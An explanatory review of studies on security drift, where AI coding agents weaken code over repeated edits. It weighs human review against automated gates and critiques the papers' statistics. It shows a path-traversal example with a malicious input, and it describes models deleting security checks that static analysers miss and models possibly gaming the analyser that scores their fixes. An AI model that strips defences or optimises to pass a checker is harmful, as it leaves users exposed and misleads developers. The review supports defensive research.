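# Security drift when AI agents edit code repeatedly, and whether people or automated gates should catch it

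## Repeated edits by AI agents and how their security is measured

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used such agents daily at work.

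Developers usually ask an AI agent for a series of changes, such as a new feature one day and a speed-up the next, and each edit starts from the code the last one left. If one edit deletes a check on what users may type, the check stays missing until a person or a tool notices. Security drift is a decline in a program's security over such a series of edits, whether or not a tool reports it. The two main controls researchers have proposed are a person who reads the code between edits and software that accepts or rejects each edit automatically.

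### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a user's request. The agent puts the request into a prompt with its instructions and a list of available tools, then sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command that opens or changes a file. After a tool call, the agent adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a message for the user. Bolin calls the whole process, from request to message, a turn, and one turn can contain hundreds of tool calls. The next request starts a new turn, with the earlier conversation in the prompt and the earlier edits already in the files.

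Agents check their own work. When told to fix failing tests, Claude Code might run the tests, read the errors, find and edit the relevant files, and run the tests again, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. But ordinary tests check whether a program does its job. If no test attempts an attack, the tests pass whether or not the program has a defence against it.

Experiments usually simplify this loop. An iteration is one round in which a model or agent takes the current code and returns a changed version. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) sent code to a model with a prompt and used the code it returned as the next input, with no person in between. Each of these iterations was a single model reply, while a turn of a modern agent may include dozens of edits and several test runs. A result "after ten iterations" therefore does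 not translate directly into ten requests to Claude Code.

### One deleted check

The following Python function returns a report from a folder on a server. The user supplies the name.

```python
def read_report(name):
    path = os.path.normpath("/srv/reports/" + name)
    if not path.startswith("/srv/reports/"):
        raise ValueError("not allowed")
    with open(path) as f:
        return f.read()
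```

The call to `normpath` works out where the path leads, and the next two lines refuse anything outside the reports folder. A developer asks an agent to simplify the function and gets this:

```python
def read_report(name):
    with open("/srv/reports/" + name) as f:
        return f.read()
```

The two versions behave identically for ordinary report names. If the name is `../../etc/passwd`, the old version raises an error, but the new one goes up two folders and returns the system's list of user accounts.

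The deleted lines are a protection mechanism, as defined in the *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A protection mechanism is behaviour that helps to enforce a security policy, such as an input validation routine. The glossary defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw, resulting from a weakness, that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The missing check is a weakness that no attacker can reach if only the program itself calls `read_report`, with fixed names, but it becomes a vulnerability once a web page passes a visitor's text to the function.

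The CWE catalogue numbers each type of weakness. This one is CWE-22, path traversal. Another, CWE-89, is SQL injection, in which an attacker's text reaches a database as a command.

A vulnerability's type does not determine its severity, which the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores on a scale up to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists the bands for CVSS version 3.0 as low (0.1–3.9), medium (4.0–6.9), high (7.0–8.9) and critical (9.0–10.0). MITRE's *CWE-22* entry, which covers path traversal, lists possible consequences from reading unexpected files to overwriting programs and executing the attacker's code, so two path traversal flaws can fall in quite different bands. Some studies count vulnerabilities in every band and others only the top two, so their percentages are not comparable.

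### Three instruments

A static analyser, also called a SAST (static application security testing) tool, looks for known vulnerable patterns in source code without running it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) explains how three analysers common in this field differ. Bandit parses a Python program into a syntax tree and runs security plugins over it. Semgrep matches written rules against the structure of the code. CodeQL stores the program in a database and traces data across functions, for instance from a web form to a file operation.

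In the example above, a crude rule that flags every `open()` on a variable path would report both versions, which is a false alarm for the first. A tool that traces data could tell them apart if it can identify where `name` comes from and recognise the `startswith` test as a defence. An analyser with no suitable rule would report neither. Such errors are common in practice. Most static analysers raise many false alarms, and the verdicts of Semgrep and CodeQL on code written by language models often differ from those of experts. *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) notes that even several analysers combined can miss substantial numbers of vulnerabilities.

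A security test runs the program and tries to attack it. To test for path traversal, Sun and colleagues sent each application a shared set of malicious paths in several encodings, and counted an attack as successful only if the application read a planted marker file or wrote the attacker's content outside its folder. A successful exploit proves that the flaw exists, but a failed one shows only that those particular inputs did not work. One flaw can also hide another. In one of their applications, the test for badly protected credentials never triggered because missing authorisation had already exposed the data.

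Of these methods, only review by a person or a model can readily catch a missing check. A reviewer who compares the two versions of `read_report` needs no rule or prepared exploit to see that a check is gone. A careful reviewer might even object to the original version, because `normpath`, unlike the functions MITRE recommends, does not resolve symbolic links (files that point to other files). But the results depend on the reviewer's skill and attention, and on what the reviewer is asked to look for. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used reviewers' labels on 1,080 code samples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the ground truth for judging Semgrep and CodeQL. Each label covered only the one CWE class that the task targeted, not any other flaws in the sample.

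A reviewer model is a language model that examines code changes made by a separate model. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the reviewer and required it to give the line number and type of each defect. They still treat its defect counts only as an indication of trend, because the model can misread code.

### Counting over a chain

Chen and colleagues also give the clearest definitions. An iteration chain is a sequence of programs P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ, where P₀ is the original and each later program results from one iteration on the previous one. V(P) is the number of vulnerabilities that the chosen instrument finds in P.

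**Degradation rate** = (chains with V(Pₙ) > V(P₀)) ÷ (all chains)

**Safe-step rate** = (iterations with V(Pᵢ₊₁) ≤ V(Pᵢ), over all chains) ÷ (all iterations, over all chains)

The degradation rate compares the two ends of a chain and ignores the middle. The safe-step rate, which Chen and colleagues call the safety monotonicity rate, looks at every iteration separately. Take four invented chains of four iterations each:

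| Chain | V(P₀) | V(P₁) | V(P₂) | V(P₃) | V(P₄) | Safe iterations | Ends above its start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 4 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 of 4 | no |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 4 | no |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 of 4 | no |

One chain in four ends worse than it began, so the degradation rate is 25%. Thirteen of the sixteen iterations are safe, so the safe-step rate is about 81%. If the agent had avoided the temporary trouble in chain B, the safe-step rate would rise to 94%, but the degradation rate would stay at 25%. Neither rate accounts for how many vulnerabilities a chain gains, so both would stay the same if chain A ended with ten vulnerabilities instead of one.

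A high safe-step rate can make repeated edits seem safer than they are. With GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, Chen and colleagues measured a safe-step rate of 96.9% over chains of ten iterations, counting only high and critical vulnerabilities. If increases in the vulnerability count were independent across steps, about 27% of such chains would contain at least one increase. The measured degradation rate was lower, at 10.5%, presumably because counts also fall again and increases may cluster in the same chains.

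Chain D's perfect result may depend on how V is measured. Suppose V comes from a static analyser with no rule for path traversal, and the second iteration was the simplification of `read_report`. That edit makes the program exploitable, but the count stays at zero. Running an exploit after each iteration would give chain D counts of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. If the other chains kept their counts, the degradation rate would double to 50% and the safe-step rate would drop to 75% for the same sixteen edits.

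Chen and colleagues call a loss of this kind latent security degradation, meaning that an edit removes or weakens a security-critical element without triggering a static-analysis rule. In one of their cases, which is subtler than chain D, a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted a function named `validate_user_input` from a program that guards against SQL injection. The program still used parameterised queries, which pass a user's text to the database strictly as data, and neither Semgrep nor CodeQL reported anything new. The parameterised queries would probably have stopped an injection exploit too, but they were now the only defence left, and the next edit to them could remove it.

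To put a number on such losses, they define a latent degradation rate on the same pattern:

**Latent degradation rate** = (chains with S(Pₙ) > S(P₀)) ÷ (all chains)

S(P) is the number of latent security issues the reviewer model finds. Comparing the start and end of the same chain cancels part of any constant bias in the reviewer, but not its random errors.

The measured rate of security regressions can depend as much on the counting rule as on the tool used to detect them. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) studied models repairing infrastructure-as-code, which is text that specifies cloud servers and storage. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, both available by December 2024, and the static analyser Checkov, which tests settings such as encryption. A single check can apply to several resources. If two storage buckets pass the encryption check and one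 fails it after an edit, this counts as a regression under their standard rule but not under their strict rule, because the other bucket still passes. Of 5,968 repair sequences, 13.8% contained a regression under the standard rule and 3.3% under the strict rule.

Agyekum and Santos call the lower figure the defensible one. It seems better to treat it as a minimum, since the strict rule misses a bucket that did lose its encryption. The standard rule can overcount by recording a regression where one bucket passed and another failed all along.

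They also criticise the common practice of reporting the best score reached so far at each iteration, since that score can never fall. In their data, the actual share of checks passed fell from 83.4% to 82.6% at the fifth iteration, and a developer who keeps the latest version gets the 82.6%.

### Where a person or a gate can step in

Both proposed controls occupy the same place in the loop:

1. A developer requests a change to the current program, Pᵢ.
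2. The agent edits Pᵢ and returns a candidate.
3. A person or a piece of software examines the candidate.
4. An accepted candidate becomes Pᵢ₊₁, and the next request builds on it. After a rejection the agent tries again, or the chain continues from Pᵢ.

A human checkpoint is a point between iterations at which a person must examine the code before the agent continues. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an ordinary session in which the user directs each turn and receives code that the agent has already edited and tested. The user can review that code but doesn't have to read it before typing the next request. Claude Code's Manual mode comes closer to a checkpoint because it asks for permission before file edits and shell commands. Its Auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier that blocks risky actions, which is different from checking whether a program has kept its defences.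 In recent versions, Anthropic has made Auto the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

An automated gate is a software check that runs after an iteration and accepts the change, rejects it or sends it back. The simplest useful gate accepts a change only if V has not risen. If the same instrument does the gating and the measuring, the safe-step rate is necessarily 100% and the degradation rate zero. In the toy case, a gate that uses the static analyser would stop the rises in chains A and B but accept the deletion of the check in chain D. Testing a gate therefore requires an instrument that the gate does not use.

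Shukla and colleagues recommend requiring a developer to review the code between iterations as the primary defence. Chen and colleagues propose automated gates but concede that developers will sometimes need to overrule them.

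## Experiments that follow one program through ten rewrites

Shukla and colleagues base their call for human review on an experiment with ten programs in C and Java. They vetted each program for security, then had GPT-4o rewrite it ten times in a row, with nobody correcting the code between rewrites. They presented the results at an IEEE symposium on technology and society in September 2025.

Each program went through four separate chains of ten rewrites, with one chain for each kind of prompt. The prompts asked for more efficient code, new features, better security, or simply for an improvement. With ten programs, this made 40 chains and 400 new versions.

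GPT-4o produced 40 chains of rewrites, and no program went through more than ten rewrites in a row. The abstract describes the experiment as 40 rounds of improvement, which can easily be misread as one program rewritten 40 times. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of AI-written code, repeats the wording.

### Flaws by prompt and by stage

Shukla and colleagues found 387 vulnerabilities using several static analysers and manual review. Prompts for new features produced 158, including 29 critical ones. Prompts for better security produced 38, including seven critical ones. Efficiency prompts and open-ended prompts produced the other 191.

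A request for security led to about three quarters fewer flaws than a request for features. About 18% of the flaws were critical in both groups, but seven critical flaws are too few to draw firm conclusions about severity.

The average number of vulnerabilities per version rose from 2.1 in the early rewrites to 4.7 in the middle ones and 6.2 in the late ones. These averages look too high for a total of 387, since even 2.1 flaws in each of 400 versions would make 840. The total probably counts each flaw once, while the averages count it again in every later version that still contains it. If so, each chain picked up nearly ten flaws on average, and some had probably disappeared by the late versions, which averaged only 6.2.

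Only 27 of the 100 rewrites with a security prompt produced a net improvement in security. The programs had already passed a security check, so the first rewrite had little to improve. The other 73 rewrites didn't necessarily do harm, because any that left security unchanged are counted among them. The result shows that "make this more secure" is an unreliable instruction for code that is already in decent shape.

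### The 37.6% figure

The best-known result of the experiment is that critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6% after five iterations. The published tables cannot confirm this figure or rule it out, because they give counts by severity only for whole chains, and their averages for early, middle and late versions combine all severities. Those averages more than doubled between the early and middle rewrites, so if the 37.6% figure is right, critical vulnerabilities grew far more slowly than vulnerabilities overall, which is possible.

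The baseline for the increase is also unclear. If the vetting removed every critical flaw from the original programs, a percentage increase from that count of zero would have no meaning. The baseline would then have to be some later version, perhaps the first rewrite. The size of the change is just as hard to judge, because an increase from 8 critical flaws to 11 and one from 80 to 110 are both 37.5%, and only the larger one would be convincing evidence.

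Other papers have since cited the figure with a different meaning. Agyekum and Santos, who designed their study of cloud configurations as a conceptual replication, cite it as a 37.6% increase in vulnerabilities in general. They found a regression in 13.8% of their repair sequences and call this rate lower than that of general code. They warn that the metrics differ, but the two figures can't be compared at all, because the 37.6% is growth in a count and the 13.8% is a share of sequences. A count can grow by 37.6% because a few programs got much worse or because most of them got slightly worse.

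### A test that does not fit the design

Shukla and colleagues used an analysis of variance to test whether the number of vulnerabilities changes from one iteration to the next. This method compares the differences between the ten iterations with the scatter within each one. They report the result as F(9, 90), where the numbers in brackets are degrees of freedom. Ten iterations give the 9, and 100 independent measurements, ten for each iteration, would give the 90.

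The experiment's 400 measurements were not independent, because each version keeps most of the previous version's code, including its flaws. A repeated-measures test accounts for this by following each chain over time. For 40 chains, it would have 9 and 351 degrees of freedom (351 = 9 × 39), or 9 and 324 if it also separated the four prompts.

The effect size is wrong too. Eta squared is the share of all the variation that the differences between groups account for, and the appendix gives the sums of squares needed to calculate it:

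**η²** = 1842.3 ÷ (1842.3 + 1286.5) ≈ 0.59

Shukla and colleagues report 0.42. The share within the groups is 0.41, so they may have used the wrong sum, though 0.41 doesn't match exactly either.

The sums of squares probably come from all 400 versions, so the mistake is probably in the 90 degrees of freedom. If the test used the number of vulnerabilities per version, with ten measurements per iteration, a between-group sum of squares of 1842.3 would put a typical iteration's average about 4.3 vulnerabilities away from the overall average. But the early, middle and late averages span only 4.1 from lowest to highest. With 40 measurements per iteration, the typical distance falls to about 2.1, which fits much better.

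If so, the correct test might well give a stronger result than the published one. An increase from 2.1 to 6.2 vulnerabilities is large and unlikely to be noise. But all 40 chains start from the same ten programs, so one unusually fragile program affects four chains. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o tended to add flaws to these programs, but weak evidence for any exact rate.

### Twenty-four programs and four models

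Chen and colleagues published a larger experiment of the same kind in March 2026. They used 24 programs, half in Python and half in Java, from six areas: databases, input handling, authentication, resource limits, cryptography and file paths. The programs ranged from 25 to 392 lines, averaging 124, and each came with 5 to 20 tests. The researchers modelled them on security components from well-known open-source projects and gave each complete defences at the start. This made losses easier to observe, but it also gave the programs more defences to lose than ordinary code of the same length.

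The four kinds of prompt were nearly the same as in the earlier experiment: new features, better performance, stronger security and a vague request. With 24 programs and four prompts, each model produced 96 chains of ten iterations. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so the same prompt can produce different code each time. Each model ran each combination of program and prompt only once, so the results don't show how much a chain would vary if repeated.

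With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with. This count includes every severity that Semgrep reported under its default rules. The rate depended on the prompt:

| Prompt | Chains that ended worse | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 52.8% | 79.6 |
| Vague request | 44.5% | 60.5 |
| Performance | 38.2% | 40.6 |
| Security | 28.6% | 36.4 |

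Feature requests did the most damage and security requests the least, as in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues. The two experiments used different programs and shared only one language, Java, so their agreement makes this pattern more credible than any single percentage. Still, more than a quarter of the chains got worse even when every prompt asked for stronger security.

The prompts that led to more changed lines also led to more degradation. But among chains with the same prompt, the correlation between changed lines and degradation was weak (0.07 to 0.16), so the number of changed lines alone is a poor predictor of which chain will degrade.

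Chen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, this time counting only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their published safe-step rates of 96.9%, 98.1% and 96.6%.

| Model | Chains that ended worse | Average change in count | Steps that raised the count | Chains with at least one rise, if steps were independent |
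|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 | 3.1% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 | 1.9% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 | 3.4% | 29% |

The drop from 43.7% to 10.5% or less could come from better models, a stricter counting rule, or both. The GPT-4o rate includes flaws of all severities, while the rates for the other models include only critical and high-severity flaws. A chain whose only new flaw is medium-severity therefore counts as worse for GPT-4o but as unchanged for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Chen and colleagues do not report a GPT-4o rate under the stricter rule or rates for the other models under the broader one, and they say the 43.7% is not meant for ranking models.

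The order of the three later models is not certain either. With 96 chains, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 18% for GPT-5-Nano and about 2% to 10% for DeepSeek-V3. The real uncertainty is larger because four chains share each program. Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-5-Nano without protection in a comparison of defences, where 11.5% of the chains ended worse.

For two of the three models in the table, the average number of serious vulnerabilities fell slightly over ten iterations, because some chains got worse while others got better, and the changes nearly cancelled out. A developer with one program can't rely on that average, since their program may be one that gets worse. But the results for these two models don't support the idea that serious flaws pile up steadily in every program, which the averages for GPT-4o in the experiment by Shukla and colleagues might suggest.

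### Counts that rise and fall again

Between 1.9% and 3.4% of single iterations raised the number of serious vulnerabilities, and this risk adds up over a chain. If GPT-5-Nano's iterations were independent, its 3.1% rate would give 27% of ten-step chains at least one rise (1 − 0.969¹⁰), but only 10.5% of its chains ended worse than they started.

GPT-5-Nano went through 960 steps, and the count rose in about 30 of them, but only about ten of its 96 chains ended worse. DeepSeek-V3 had about 33 rises and four chains that ended worse. Rises outnumbered the chains that ended worse because either several rises fell in the same chain or the count came down again before the end. The published rates don't show which happened more often, but DeepSeek-V3's results on the database programs show that recovery was common. There, 12.5% of its steps raised the count, the highest rate for any model and area,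 yet none of the chains ended worse and the average count fell by 0.88.

That fall also means that Semgrep reported serious flaws in the original database programs, despite their complete defences. These findings may have been false alarms or real flaws that Chen and colleagues overlooked. Either way, a chain can lose one of them, gain a new flaw and end with the same total, so the degradation rate counts it as stable.

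Agyekum and Santos measured recovery directly in their cloud configurations, though with older models. Under their standard counting rule, 36.6% of the checks broken by an iteration passed again later in the same sequence, and 80.4% of these recoveries came in the next iteration. Under their strict rule, 44.0% recovered. In more than a quarter of all sequences, at least one check flipped back and forth between passing and failing.

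These models received a list of failed checks after every iteration, but the models in Chen and colleagues' ten-step chains did not. Their recovery rate is therefore not a good estimate for unprotected chains. It does show that looking only at the last version can be misleading. If a developer releases the program after the fourth iteration, the release includes any flaw that would have disappeared in the fifth. For anyone who releases code often, the rate per step matters at least as much as the rate per chain.

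The per-step rate also varies along the chain. In Agyekum and Santos's data, 22.8% of first repairs broke at least one check under the standard rule. The rate peaked at 29.5% in the third repair and fell to 20.8% in the fifth. These rates are not evidence that each iteration is more dangerous than the last. However, sequences stopped once they passed every check, so the later iterations cover a different and probably harder set of tasks.

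### Totals that do not add up

Several numbers in Chen and colleagues' tables can't all be right. The clearest case is their measure of reliability, for which Claude Opus 4.5 looked for problems such as unfinished methods, resource leaks and broken interfaces after the last iteration, and they compared the count with the original program's. For DeepSeek-V3, they report that 46.9% of the chains got worse overall, but the rates for the six areas range from 62.5% to 87.5%. The overall rate should be a weighted average of the six, so it can't be lower than all of them.

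The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same problem. Its overall reliability figure is 52.5%, but its figures are 62.5% for Java and 58.1% for Python. Since every chain was in one of these two languages, the overall rate must lie between 58.1% and 62.5%.

Some of the percentages don't fit the stated number of chains. Each area should have 16 chains per model, so every rate should be a multiple of 6.25%, but GPT-5-Nano's rate for authentication is 5.0%. The GPT-4o experiment should have 24 chains per prompt, but 52.8% of 24 is 12.7 chains. The four rates for GPT-4o also average 41.0%, not 43.7%.

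The most likely explanation is that different rows come from different sets of runs. DeepSeek-V3's rates by area look like fractions of seven or eight chains rather than 16, while its overall rates are consistent with its rates for the two languages. If this is right, the overall security figures may be sound. DeepSeek-V3's 4.2% matches four chains out of 96, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 6.2% matches six. The overall safe-step rates also fall within the range of the subgroup rates. The rates for individual areas and the overall reliability figures are much less trustworthy, and small differences between any of the numbers mean little.

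Chen and colleagues also argue from the reliability figures that static analysis and the reviewer model detect different things. Static analysis found that 4.2% to 10.5% of chains got worse, while the reviewer found that 42.5% to 52.5% did. The two surely do detect different things, but this comparison mixes security flaws with ordinary bugs, such as unfinished methods, most of which don't help an attacker. Their separate run of GPT-5-Nano without protection gives a fairer comparison, because there the reviewer counted only latent security issues. It found that 12.5% of chains got worse, against 11.5% by static analysis.

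The two rates are almost equal, but they may come from different chains. The share of chains that lost security could be anywhere from about one in eight, if the two groups overlap completely, to nearly one in four, if they don't overlap at all. Chen and colleagues don't report the overlap, which would have been the most useful number for judging how much a static analyser misses.

### Rewrites that improve security

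Repeated rewriting can also make code safer. Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, gave five open code models 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages. Each model then revised its code three times. For each revision, it received its earlier attempts, the findings of a static analyser and a request for small, targeted changes. The share of secure programs rose from 70.74% to 79.43%, and most of the gain came in the first two revisions.

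Datta and colleagues counted repairs and regressions separately, which few studies do. In each round, they measured the share of programs that went from insecure to secure and the share that went from secure to insecure. The net gain, which is the first share minus the second, was 8.7 percentage points over three rounds.

Their result is probably too favourable. The same analyser scored the programs and produced the feedback the models used to fix them, so a model could improve its score by avoiding the patterns the analyser recognises. They also counted incomplete code as insecure, so a revision that only finished a program could count as a security repair.

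Newer models show a similar improvement. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) had five coding assistants build a small web application with a login page. The assistants ran on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When given only a description of the application, they often left out protections such as a limit on login attempts. The researchers then gave the assistants guidelines from the US standard for digital identity and asked them to list what was missing from their code and add it. This prompt produced the best results of the four kinds tested. The researchers checked the code by hand and attacked the running applications to confirm which protections were missing.

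The experiment included only one round of checking and rewriting, so it can't show what would have happened by the tenth. It also tested mostly for protections the guidelines listed. An assistant that follows a checklist may still remove a protection that isn't on it.

These findings are compatible with the losses in the ten-step chains. Shukla and colleagues started from vetted code, where a rewrite could do much more harm than good. Datta and colleagues started from first drafts, more than a quarter of them insecure. Their models also received specific findings to fix, while GPT-4o received only a general request. An agent is much more likely to improve security when it repairs named flaws in a rough draft than when it rewrites finished code for the tenth time.

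### Old models and short files

All four models in the ten-step experiments were old by December 2026. Chen and colleagues used versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. GPT-5-Nano was a small, cheap model even when it was new. None of the percentages above is a reliable estimate for a current coding agent.

Current models are probably better, but it is hard to say how much better. Kadam tested thirteen of them and found that more capable models write more secure code. Even so, the leading agents produced working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks in SusVibes, a benchmark built from real software projects. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) compared how often code from successive versions of several developers' models works with how often it is also secure. For models from Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot, the gap first widened and later narrowed,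 so a newer version is not always safer. Both studies looked at separate tasks, though, and a model that writes secure code from scratch may still drop a security check when it edits someone else's code.

Another limitation is that each program was a single file, and the longest one Chen and colleagues used had 392 lines. The model could see the whole program at every step, including the defences it was supposed to keep. That should make them easier to preserve than in a large application, where a security check may be in a file the agent never opens. But a model that returns a whole new version each time could drop any line, while a modern agent often changes only a few. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

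Neither experiment compared the models with programmers who made the same changes. People also introduce flaws when they add features, and a program that does more has more places to attack, so some of the increase under the feature prompts might have happened even if people had written the code.

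## Tests with changing requirements and whole applications

In the ten-rewrite experiments, a model without tools received the same kind of request at every step. Requests in real work vary more, and modern agents have tools. Several newer studies come closer to real work, but those that measure security use short conversations or a handful of applications, and those with long series of requests only check whether the program still works.

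### Three requests in place of one

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MT-Sec, a benchmark for code that a model writes over several requests. Its 792 tasks, each with tests for function and security, came from two older benchmarks. GPT-4o turned each task into three conversations of three requests each, for a total of 2,376 conversations. In an expansion conversation, the user asks for more functionality step by step. In an editing conversation, the user revises earlier requests, and in a refactoring conversation, the user asks for the code to be reorganised without changing what it does.

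One original task asks for a function that runs system commands chosen by the user, which is dangerous if an attacker can insert a second command into the first. In the expansion version, the model first writes a function for commands without arguments, then allows one argument, then any number. In the editing version, the user wants a fixed command at first and later changes their mind. Both versions end with the same function as the original task, so the same tests apply to the final code.

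Rawal and colleagues ran 32 models on these conversations, and also ran GPT-5 inside three coding agents, Codex, Aider and OpenHands. They found that the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell by 20 to 27% when the work was spread over several requests.

If that range means percentage points, it fits the expansion conversations best. Claude Opus 4 lost 21 points in those conversations, and GPT-5 lost 21 to 27 points inside the three agents but 16.5 without an agent. Averaged over all three kinds of conversation, Claude Opus 4 fell about 12 points, from 51.9% to 40.0%.

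### Lost correctness and lost security

A program can drop out of the "correct and secure" group because it stops working or because it works but has a security flaw. Rawal and colleagues also report how many programs were correct but insecure, so the two causes can be separated:

**Insecure share** = correct but insecure ÷ (correct and secure + correct but insecure)

When Claude Opus 4 was given a single request, 51.9% of its programs were correct and secure, and 12.7% were correct but insecure. About 20% of the correct programs were therefore insecure (12.7 ÷ 64.6). The table gives the same calculation for the other conditions.

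| System | One request | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 20% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 25% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-5 in Codex | 23% | 35% | 29% | 25% |
| GPT-5 in Aider | 22% | 37% | 26% | 19% |
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 26% | 39% | 31% | 26% |

Expansion raised the share of insecure programs for all five systems. Claude Opus 4's share rose from 20% with single requests to 32% with expansion conversations. This increase is too large to be noise, since the model wrote about 510 working programs from single requests and 360 from expansion conversations. Its smaller increase to 24% after editing could be noise.

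Still, most of the headline drop comes from lost correctness. If Claude Opus 4's insecure share had stayed at 20%, its correct-and-secure rate in expansion would have fallen from 51.9% to 36.6% because fewer programs worked. It actually fell to 30.8%, so lost correctness explains about 15 of the 21 points and lost security about 6. For GPT-5 without an agent, the split is about 13 points to 4. Citing the 20 to 27% drop as a fall in security therefore overstates that fall roughly fourfold.

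Even the smaller figure may overstate the rise, because different programs work in each condition. If the models mostly fail on tasks that are easy to secure, the insecure share of working programs rises without any program becoming less secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its benchmark, SusVibes, by comparing models only on tasks that all of them solved. Comparing only the tasks solved with both one request and three would show how much of the rise in MT-Sec is real.

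The refactoring conversations come closest to a before-and-after measurement, because their first request contains the essentials of the original task and the next two only ask for the code to be reorganised. Claude Opus 4 produced fewer working programs after refactoring (58.8% against 64.6%), but the working ones were not noticeably less secure. The other two kinds of conversation have no such baseline, because their first request is for a different program. Rawal and colleagues did not test the code after the first or second request, so their results can't show whether a flaw was there from the start or came in later.

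### Why several requests are harder

The drop might occur simply because longer conversations give the model more text to process. To check this, Rawal and colleagues replaced the first two requests with unrelated tasks. On the subset of the benchmark they used, o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, was correct and secure on 56.8% of single requests, 58% when unrelated requests came first, and 38.7% in expansion conversations. When they joined the three expansion requests into one long prompt, it scored 51.8%. The more complicated instructions therefore account for about 5 of the 18 points lost. The rest seems to come from the model having to build on its own earlier answers.

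They also tested longer conversations, with 50 tasks and three models. The share of o4-mini's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 48% after three requests to 42% after five and 38% after seven, and was still 38% after ten. That drop is only five programs, and the figures don't separate lost security from lost correctness.

In another of their experiments, small edits were less safe than complete rewrites. Six models wrote a full program for the first request of an editing conversation, then returned only the changed lines for the next two. The insecure share was higher for all six than when they returned the whole program each time. It rose from 33% to 43% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 29% to 40% for GPT-4o, but only from 23% to 26% for OpenAI's o3. None of these models is newer than April 2025, and the newest did best, so current agents may be much less prone to this problem.

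Reminders about security helped a little. In the expansion conversations, describing the relevant vulnerability raised o4-mini's correct-and-secure rate from 30.6% to 35.5% when the description came with the last request, but only to 32.3% when it came with every request. In some of the conversations with repeated reminders, a model wrote the right defence early on, then introduced an error when it reworked that defence after another reminder. This is security drift in the strict sense, although Rawal and colleagues only give examples and don't count how often it happened.

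Test results helped far more. When o3, running in Aider, retried once with results from the benchmark's own tests, the share of its expansion solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 37.8% to 78.1%. The benchmark used the same tests to score the code, so the gain may not extend to other attacks.

### Two applications and thirty pull requests

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* describes a test that DryRun Security, a company that sells code-scanning tools, published in March 2026. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each built a web app for tracking children's allergies and a racing game with player accounts and high scores, adding one feature at a time. Together the agents submitted 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can examine before they join the main code.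 The prompts gave no security guidance.

DryRun's own product scanned every pull request, as well as the complete code before the first feature and after the last one:

| Application | Before | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing game | 0 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Web app | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 |

Five of the six builds ended with more issues than they started with. This was almost inevitable for the game, because its starting code had no issues and any flaw would raise the count. The web app is more informative because its count could also fall. It rose under Claude and Gemini and fell by one under Codex, although the final Codex code still had a flaw that let a temporary login token bypass a check.

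The scans produced 143 findings, and 26 of the 30 pull requests had at least one. The six final scans found only 53 issues, so 143 is not the number of flaws left in the applications. The other 90 or so findings must be repeats, flaws that later changes removed, or flaws that only show up when the tool examines one pull request at a time.

Many flaws came from protections that the agents wrote but never connected. Every codebase contained code to limit how often a user can send requests, but no agent switched it on. In the game, all three agents checked logins on ordinary web requests but not on the separate live connection to the server. Other flaws appeared early and remained. At the end of the project, Claude's version of the game still had an unprotected destructive function from the first pull request. Most of the serious flaws in the finished games came from the third pull request,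 which added player logins and saved games.

In this test, security got worse mainly because new features introduced flaws that nobody fixed. There is little sign that agents deleted working defences, which was the danger in the ten-rewrite experiments. But each agent built each application only once, and DryRun has a commercial interest in finding flaws. Its product was also the only tool used to find them, so the test can't show how many findings were false or how many flaws the product missed.

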